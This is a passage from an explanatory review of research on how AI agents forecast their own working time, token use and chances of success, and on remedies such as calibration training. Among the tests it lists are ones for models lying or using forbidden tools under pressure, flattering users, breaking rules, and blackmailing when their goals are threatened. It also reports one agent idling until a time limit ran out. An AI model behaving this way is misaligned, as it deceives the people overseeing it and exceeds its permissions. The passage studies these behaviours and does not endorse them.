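| Everything goes as poorly as it possibly could | 48.6 days | 49% |

Unlike the people Tanner and Carlson asked about exercise, these students gave different answers to the plain question and the ideal one. But their plain forecast was only 6.5 days longer than their ideal forecast, when it needed to be 28 days longer to be accurate, so they still came close to forecasting a flawless project.

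In another study, students thought aloud while they predicted when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about their plans, 7% were about past experience and 3% were about problems that might come up. In a third study, students who first recalled when they had finished similar assignments were still too optimistic. The bias disappeared only among students who also had to describe how the usual pattern could repeat this time. Their forecasts still missed by about two days on average, as much as everyone else's, because some of them now finished earlier than they had predicted.

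These studies apply only loosely to agents. In the third study, students typically took almost a week to finish an assignment that required about an hour of work, because they spent most of the week on other things. An agent starts at once and has nothing else to do, so it can finish late only if the work itself takes longer than it expected.

An agent spends no time repairing a mistake it doesn't notice, even one that ruins the run. The flawless-execution hypothesis therefore predicts that agents' time forecasts will be too short only to the extent that agents notice problems and react to them. They do seem to react. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, tested eight models on 500 software repair tasks. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. When a model attempted the same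 task several times, it repeatedly viewed and edited the same files more often in its most expensive runs.

### Minutes for work that takes seconds

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how long they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or summarizing a text, and then timed them. The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the real duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models typically gave estimates that were too short, with medians of 0.78 times for Qwen3-8B and 0.55 times for OLMo3-7B, and their estimates had no clear relationship to how long the tasks took. The abstract's summary that estimates were four to seven times too long is therefore true only of the two OpenAI models.

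Garikaparthi's explanation is that models have read how long tasks take people but have never observed their own speed. They could not work out their speed from the prompt, because the same reply might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another. By this explanation, models repeat human figures when they estimate their own time. The experiment does not test this directly, because Garikaparthi did not ask the models how long a person would need.

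The ranking test gives better evidence about how models make their estimates. When two tasks were chosen at random, models almost always identified the one that would take longer, because the differences in time were large. Garikaparthi therefore selected 26 difficult pairs, including 11 in which the task that looked harder took less time. For example, summarizing a medical report took 15 seconds, while writing a short story took 22 because the story was longer. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of these 11 pairs. A model that based its estimates on the reply it would write, even a flawless one, should have predicted that the story would be longer.

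This result is fragile because it rests on only 11 pairs. A model that guessed would do this badly about 3% of the time, but Garikaparthi tested four models, and if all four guessed, the chance that at least one would do this badly is about 13%. The other three models got five or six pairs right, about what guessing would produce. In three of the pairs, the two durations differed by less than 5%.

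Even right after finishing a task, the models misjudged how long it had taken. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that took 19.

Garikaparthi also gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o six tasks with many steps, such as building a web page or debugging a small project, and reports that their time forecasts were off by a factor of 5 to 10. GPT-5 finished each task in about a minute, after forecasting 6 to 26 times as long. GPT-4o's forecasts were more than ten times too long for two runs that lasted about ten seconds. Its other four runs lasted just over ten minutes, and its forecasts were too short for three of them. GPT-4o failed four of the six tasks, apparently the four with long runs. Those runs ended within seven seconds of the same length, so they probably hit a time limit. GPT-4o's forecasts could therefore be too short, as in the planning fallacy,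 when a run went badly.

### Forecasts for longer work

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three newer models on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including exam questions, software repairs, office work and AI research. Each agent forecast its completion time in one session and did the task in another, without a time limit.

| Model | Median forecast | Median real time | Forecasts that were too long | Average ratio of forecast to real time | Typical miss in either direction |
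|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | About 3 | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6 times |

Both papers therefore find that leading commercial models expect their work to take longer than it does, the reverse of the planning fallacy. The error is much smaller in AgentTime, at least for Astra and Fable, whose forecasts were also often too short. AgentTime's longer tasks may explain part of the difference, because an estimate in minutes is closer for work that really takes minutes. When Garikaparthi had GPT-5 reason more before answering, the work took longer and the median estimate fell from 7.8 to 3.8 times the real duration.

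Results differ on whether agents forecast more time for longer tasks. In AgentTime, when one task took ten times as long as another, Sol and Fable typically forecast about eight times as long for it, and Astra about 13 times. But these tasks range from seconds to many hours, so ranking them by length is closer to ranking Garikaparthi's random pairs than the difficult ones. On a narrower set of tasks, rebuilding programs from their documentation and behavior, two older models gave nearly the same forecast every time. Claude Opus 4.8's forecasts averaged 99 minutes and GPT-5.5's averaged 72. Opus seemed well calibrated because its runs happened to average 85 minutes, while GPT-5.5's averaged 17.5.

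Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also tested whether models just repeat human working times. In about 4,100 short sessions, they asked Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take "you", a leading AI agent or a skilled human professional. Fable's estimate for the human was about four times its estimate for itself, and Sol's was about three times. The estimates gave the models no advantage over people on short tasks but made them about ten times faster on long ones. Because the models give themselves shorter times than people overall, copying human times cannot be the whole explanation. They may start from a human time and not shorten it enough.

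### Keeping to a time limit

An agent can work for a requested length of time without being able to forecast how long a task will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told the agents to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours, and counted a run as on time if it ended within 5% of the request. Astra was on time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times as long, Astra worked 12 times as long, Sol five times and Fable less than twice. Fable mostly worked for as long as it judged the task needed.

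Astra's runs typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.18, but its forecasts were off by a factor of 2.9. Astra could check a clock while it worked. In 14 of the 158 runs the researchers reviewed, it appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up.

The clock also explains why agents estimate the length of past runs better than future ones. Asked how long a finished run had taken, Sol was typically off by a factor of only 1.07 when it could see the full record, which contains timestamps and the durations of commands. When the researchers removed these cues, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for Fable and Astra. This fits with the poor estimates that the models Garikaparthi tested gave immediately after a task, since those models had no timestamps.

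Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did not test whether telling agents about their errors improves later forecasts. Garikaparthi tried this on a small scale. GPT-5's estimates for five tasks were 13.2 times too long on average. After it was told how far off it had been on one of these tasks, its estimates for five others were 2.3 times too long. The new tasks may have been easier to estimate, so this is only weak evidence that feedback helps.

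### Tokens instead of minutes

A forecast that is too long does not show that the agent expected trouble. Forecasts of working time combine the number of steps with the time each step takes, and an error in one can hide an error in the other. Suppose an agent forecasts a flawless run of 40 steps at 30 seconds each, or 20 minutes in all. It then needs 60 steps because of repairs, but each takes only 10 seconds, so it finishes in 10 minutes. Its forecast is twice as long as the run, even though it left out every repair.

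When Fable 5 and Sol explained the forecasts for their own work, they listed the technical steps and never mentioned that they were AI agents. This is Kahneman and Tversky's internal approach, and the forecasts may also have assumed that the agents would work at human speed.

Forecasts in tokens partly avoid this problem, because people don't measure their work in tokens, so there are no human figures to borrow. These forecasts err in the opposite direction and are usually too low. Bai and colleagues let their eight models inspect each software project and then predict how many tokens the repair would take. All eight underestimated their use, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had five models estimate at every step how much more they would need to finish, in four settings that ranged from a box-pushing puzzle to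 managing a warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, estimates were too low more often than too high.

The flawless-execution hypothesis predicts that agents will underestimate how many tokens they use, but there are other explanations. An agent rereads its whole record at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the agent writes or receives 50,000 tokens but reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000. A forecast that left out the rereading would be far too low even if it accounted for every mistake. Rereading can't be the only cause, because the models in Bai and colleagues' experiment also underestimated the tokens they would write, which rereading does not affect. The models may also have based their estimates on ordinary chats about code, which use about a thousandth as many tokens as an agent's run.

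Lin and colleagues found that weaker models were more optimistic about what they would need. Forecasts that ignored mistakes would produce this pattern, but so would similar low forecasts from every model, because weaker models take longer. In the software tasks, Qwen3-235B needed an average of 63 turns and Claude Opus 4.7 needed 12.

Some of the error is unavoidable, because the same agent can use very different numbers of tokens on the same task. A good forecaster would allow for this by stating a wide range. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4's ranges should have contained the actual number of tokens 90% of the time but did so only 53% of the time.

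A better test would have the agent forecast how many commands it will run and how many will fail. Neither number depends on the agent's speed or on how often it rereads its record. If the agent forecasts no failures and fifteen commands fail, it left its errors out of the forecast.

### Too long and too confident

Judging by their forecasts of working time, agents probably do not picture their own run in realistic detail, at the speed they actually work. These forecasts do not show how agents predict success, however. A model could take a duration from texts about similar projects and still judge its chance of success by imagining that its plan works.

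The two kinds of error occur in the same runs. In the program-rebuilding experiment, GPT-5.5 predicted it would need about four times as long as it did, and after the run it overestimated its score on the hidden tests by about 20 percentage points. Opus 4.8 overestimated its score by about as much. Sol also overestimated its time and its scores in a later version of the experiment, while Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than ten points.

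An agent could overestimate both its time and its score because it plans more work than it does. If GPT-5.5 expected to spend 72 minutes probing and testing the program but stopped after 17.5, both its time and its score would fall short of its forecasts. A run that followed the whole plan would then take longer than the real one, so the flawless-execution hypothesis would predict time forecasts that are too long. Sol's runs fit this explanation. It usually stopped after about half an hour, however complex the program was, and scored 82%, while Opus 5 typically worked for 93 minutes and scored 97%.

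In the larger experiment, however, more time did not usually help. The longest request was typically 16 times the shortest, but it raised the score on only about a quarter of the tasks. Unfinished plans also cannot explain why GPT-5 expected single replies to take six times as long as they did.

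## Whether a record of past results or training corrects the forecasts

GPT-5's time estimates seemed to improve after it learned how far off an earlier one had been, and forecasts of success might improve too. If the only thing missing from an agent's forecast is its own error rate, the agent should forecast well once it knows that rate. In the earlier 50-step example, an agent that knew its 2% error rate per step could correctly forecast 33% instead of 90%. Knowing this rate would help little if the agent misjudges what its tasks require, because it can then fail often even if it makes few errors in execution.

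Telling an agent its past success rate is easier because nobody has to find out which step went wrong, but it is a weaker test of the flawless-execution hypothesis. An agent told that it solved 33% of similar tasks can repeat that figure as its forecast, whatever made its own forecasts too high. The models in the contract experiment stayed overconfident even though they saw their results as they went along, so this information does not always help.

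### Forecasts from a record of past behavior

Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their own behavior and asked them to predict the rest of it. Their nine tests covered twelve models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. Most of the tests concern conduct:

- favoring or disfavoring people by age, sex or race in decisions such as loans
- giving up a correct answer when the user objects
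- choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points
- using a forbidden tool, or lying, under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules for a customer, or handing the customer over to a human
- blackmail and similar acts when the model's goals are under threat

The remaining test measures ability, as the share of exam questions the model gets right in each subject.

The model predicts a rate for each condition in a test, such as each exam subject. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 means a perfect match in pattern and 0 means no relationship.

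| Who predicted, and from what | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model itself, from its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, from the same measured rates | 0.28 |

The record of past results improved the forecasts, but the model it described had no advantage in using it. Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of the same record, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Six smaller models, given their own and one another's records, predicted a model's behavior about equally well whether the record was their own (0.24) or another model's (0.25).

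These results are only loosely related to forecasts of success, because predicting whether a model will lie under pressure is different from predicting whether it will complete a task. The correlation also ignores the average level of the predictions, so a model that overestimated its accuracy by 30 points in every subject would still have a perfect correlation. Blandfort and Pawar report average errors for some of their methods but not for predictions from a record, so the study does not show whether a record reduces overconfidence.

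The exam test comes closest to a forecast of success. The models' predictions made from a description correlated at 0.06 with their real scores, those made from their record at 0.10, and those made from the questions themselves at 0.43. The average of other models' real scores was a far better predictor, at 0.83, because models largely do poorly in the same subjects. A user may therefore learn more about which tasks an agent will fail from other agents' results on those tasks than from the agent's own forecast.

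The models showed little overconfidence on the exam. They underestimated their accuracy by 8 points on average when they predicted it from a description of the exam, and overestimated it by 7 when they saw the questions. When the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the predictions were 7 points lower from the description and 2 points lower with the questions, so the models rated themselves slightly above other AI systems.

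Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behavior. The models got better at predicting the kinds of behavior in those records, but the gains did not extend broadly to other kinds. The training also changed the models' behavior, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. An agent can avoid this problem if it keeps producing new runs while it learns.

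### Training on outcomes

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B in this way. The agent worked in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At every step it chose an action and gave a forecast from 0 to 100 that the current run would succeed. Training repeated the same cycle 120 times:

1. The agent attempted each of four tasks six times.
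2. Each attempt ended in success or failure, and this result became the label for every forecast made during the attempt.
3. A scoring rule rewarded each forecast according to how close it was to the result.
4. The training algorithm compared the six attempts at a task and reinforced the steps whose results and forecasts were better than the group's average.

The labels cost nothing extra, because this kind of training needs repeated attempts anyway. The scoring rule is the Brier score turned into a reward:

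reward = 1 − (forecast − result)²

Suppose the true chance of success is 20%. An agent that forecasts 90% earns 0.99 when it succeeds and 0.19 when it fails, which averages 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.19 = 0.35. A forecast of 20% earns 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.84. Going lower doesn't help, since a forecast of 0% earns 0.80. For a forecast c and a true chance p, the average reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

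The agent can influence only the last term, which is zero when c = p, so its best answer is the true probability. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Some rules that look sensible lack this property. For example, if the reward were 1 minus the absolute difference between forecast and result, forecasting the true 20% would earn 0.68 on average, while forecasting 0% would earn 0.80. An agent would then learn to answer 0% for every task it was likely to fail.

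The reward also doesn't depend on why the agent fails. Slips, bad plans and misread requirements all lower p, so this kind of training can correct overconfidence without showing what caused it.

Hathidara trained four versions of the agent with slightly different rewards and tested them on new tasks. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 in all four, and to 0.05 in two. In a control version that got no reward for accurate forecasts, it stayed at 0.43. The share of tasks the agents solved changed little, from 20.1% before training to between 18.9% and 20.3% afterwards.

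Much of the improvement came from lowering forecasts in general. The average forecast fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs. This figure is lower than the share of runs that succeeded because failed runs have more steps. An agent that answered 5.7% every time would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054. Over whole runs, the trained agents' Brier scores were 0.044 to 0.054, barely better than this constant answer. In the first three steps, they scored between 0.14 and 0.16, at best slightly better than the 0.16 a constant forecast would score.

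The forecasts were still somewhat too high, and in at least one version the reward may be the cause. To keep the agent from answering only 0% or 100%, Hathidara added a small bonus for forecasts near 50%, equal to 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), where c is the forecast. With this bonus, an agent whose true chance of success is p earns the most on average by forecasting (p + 0.2) / 1.4, which is 18% when p is 5.7%. The agent trained with this reward averaged 16%, so the bonus could explain all of its remaining overconfidence. Two versions with a different bonus averaged about 8%.

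### Which tasks fail and which attempts fail

An agent can know how often it fails at a task without being able to tell when a particular attempt is going wrong. Suppose it solves one task in five of six attempts and another in one of six. If it forecasts 83% for every attempt at the first task and 17% for every attempt at the second, it is well calibrated and separates the easy task from the hard one. But its forecasts don't identify which attempt at the first task will fail.

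Hathidara measured these skills separately, using the forecasts from the first three steps.

| Discrimination (AUROC) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Between attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| All forecasts together, first step only | 0.56 | 0.64 to 0.70 |

Training did not detectably improve the agent's ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. This comparison used only 15 to 20 tasks that had both successes and failures, so it could have missed a moderate gain. The agent's gain in telling different tasks apart was statistically significant in only one of the four versions.

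The improvement is easier to see at the first step, before the agent has had any feedback. In one check, the untrained agent forecast a 50% chance of success at this step for all 64 tasks when it always chose its most probable wording. Trained agents could already tell some of the tasks they would fail from those they would solve. Among the top 10% of forecasts in the first three steps, the share from successful runs rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% after it.

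Results over whole runs are less informative because successful runs tend to be short, so an agent could appear to foresee failure just by losing confidence as a run continues. A forecast that falls with every step, whatever the task, had an AUROC of 0.82 over all steps of the untrained agent's runs. The untrained agent's own forecasts reached 0.74, and those of the best trained version reached 0.80.

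In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training seemed to make early forecasts better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. But the AUROC over the first three steps was still only 0.51 after training, about the same as guessing.

If an agent's slips are random, nobody can predict at the start which attempts they will ruin. But the agent can learn how often they ruin its attempts at a given kind of task, which is all it needs to correct an assumption of flawless execution. Noticing a slip afterward, by contrast, requires the agent to distinguish attempts that contain one from those that don't, which the bug-finding prompt was meant to help it do.

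### Consistent errors go unnoticed

What an agent learns about its failures may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. The models answered without reasoning, so slips could not accumulate.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on new topics. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the two figures are not fully comparable because the researchers took the later predictions from the models' internal activity instead of their words.

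Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained predictions followed. One candidate was accuracy, the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The other was consistency, which is high when the model strongly favors one answer, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / log(number of options)

H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread. If the model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong. A prediction based on consistency would be equally high in both cases.

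The models' predictions followed their accuracy more closely on questions similar to the training questions, and their consistency more closely on less familiar ones. In arithmetic, the models trained on several kinds of problem and were tested on a closely related one, multiplication by a single digit. The predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency. In medicine, the test questions came from fields missing from the training questions, such as ophthalmology, and the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency.

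On many of the medical questions, the model consistently chose a wrong answer but still predicted a high chance of being right. It never predicted less than 25%, the success rate of guessing, although it did worse than that on many questions. When models trained on arithmetic were given science or medical questions, their predictions also tracked how consistently they gave the same answer.

Yax and colleagues attribute this to the information available to the model. On familiar kinds of question, it can learn from experience which ones it gets wrong, much as an outside observer could. On new kinds, it has only its own beliefs. Because its training texts contain mistakes, it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. If it assigns 97% to a wrong answer, just as it would to a right one, it may have no internal sign that distinguishes the two.

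The same could happen with agents, though this study covered only single answers from small models. Random slips make an agent's results vary from run to run, and a forecaster that tracks consistency might pick up that variation even on an unfamiliar task. But if an agent misreads a requirement the same way every time, it fails consistently, so its forecast would stay high. Training might therefore correct forecasts for random slips on a wider range of tasks than it corrects them for misread requirements.

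### Estimating success from the whole run

Another remedy leaves the agent unchanged and estimates its success with a separate formula. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, call their version Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each word or part of a word as it writes. From these, the method calculates 48 numbers about the run:

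- 19 describe how the model's certainty changes, mostly from one step to the next.
- 14 describe the first and last steps.
- 10 describe how steady the certainty is over the run.
- 5 describe the length of the run and its steps.

The formula multiplies each of these numbers by a fitted weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability with an S-shaped curve. It is simple enough to fit with a few hundred runs whose results are known.

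Zhang and colleagues use a small model to show why certainty about the last step is not enough to predict success. In the model, a task succeeds only if three independent steps are all correct, with chances of 60%, 90% and 95%. The chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 51%, but looking only at the last step gives 95%. That forecast leaves out errors the agent may already have made, which is different from assuming before the run that it will make none.

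They tested the method on agents that could search the web and run code. In the table, the recalibrated version uses only the certainty of the last step, corrected with a formula fitted to past results.

| Test | Estimate of success | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | Agent's stated confidence | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| | Last step, recalibrated | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| | Whole run | 0.07 | 0.75 |
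| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Agent's stated confidence | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| | Last step, recalibrated | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| | Whole run | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | Agent's stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| | Last step, recalibrated | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| | Whole run | 0.03 | 0.64 |

On GPQA, using the whole run separated successes from failures clearly better than using only the last step. On Humanity's Last Exam, calibration error (ECE) fell almost to zero, but discrimination (AUROC) barely changed. The formula seems to have learned mainly that the agent rarely succeeds on that benchmark, as Hathidara's agents did over whole runs.

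A formula fitted to one test sometimes works on another. The formula fitted to SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. A formula fitted to HotpotQA itself did slightly worse, at 0.08. But on GPQA, the SimpleQA formula had an ECE of 0.30, three times that of a formula fitted to GPQA.

A formula fitted to MMLU-Pro exam questions was poorly calibrated when applied to Humanity's Last Exam. Its ECE was 0.50, compared with 0.03 for a formula fitted to Humanity's Last Exam itself. Both formulas had an AUROC of about 0.64, so the first ranked runs about as well as the second, but the average level of its forecasts was wrong. Recalibrating it on a sample of results from the new test might therefore be enough to correct the forecasts.

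Zhang and colleagues also fitted one formula to seven tests combined and applied it to 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks often require planning and several tools. Its ECE was 0.12, a little better than the 0.14 of a formula fitted to GAIA itself, but its AUROC was 0.65, a little worse than the other formula's 0.69.

Mixing tests makes such formulas look better than they are. On the seven tests combined, the five length measures alone reached an AUROC of 0.78, higher than the full method reached on any of the three tests in the table. The length measures may mostly be separating easy tests from hard ones.

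The method also depends on the model's certainty about its own words, which further training can change. In another experiment, Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs. Before this training, the model's average certainty predicted success better than its stated forecasts did, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.81 in three environments. Afterwards, the AUROC fell to 0.40 in TextWorld and 0.43 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In those two environments, the model had become more certain of its words in failed runs than in successful ones, so a formula fitted before the training would have been misleading.

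### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What it needs | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Record of past behavior in the prompt | Measured results from similar situations | Gives only a rough ranking; its effect on overconfidence is unknown |
| Training on the outcomes of runs | Repeated runs, reliable success labels and the ability to retrain the model | No clear gain in telling apart attempts at the same task |
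| Training to predict accuracy on questions | Thousands of questions with known answers and the ability to retrain the model | Misses consistent errors on unfamiliar topics |
| Formula based on the whole run | A few hundred labeled runs and access to word probabilities | Its average level can be far off on a new kind of task |

The first three can help a user decide whether to give a task to an agent. The formula uses features of the last step, so it can only help the user decide whether to trust work the agent has already done.

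All four depend on correct labels. If the tests used to judge success reject correct solutions, an agent trained on the test results learns to forecast those results, including the errors. On a benchmark with many broken tests, such an agent could be perfectly calibrated to the test results and still underestimate how often its work is correct.

A user who only wants the average forecast to match the success rate can recalibrate the agent's forecasts with a record of past results, which is much cheaper than retraining the model. Training is worth the extra cost if it helps the agent predict which tasks it will fail. Hathidara's agents improved only modestly at this, and the experiments used small models on simple text-based tasks.
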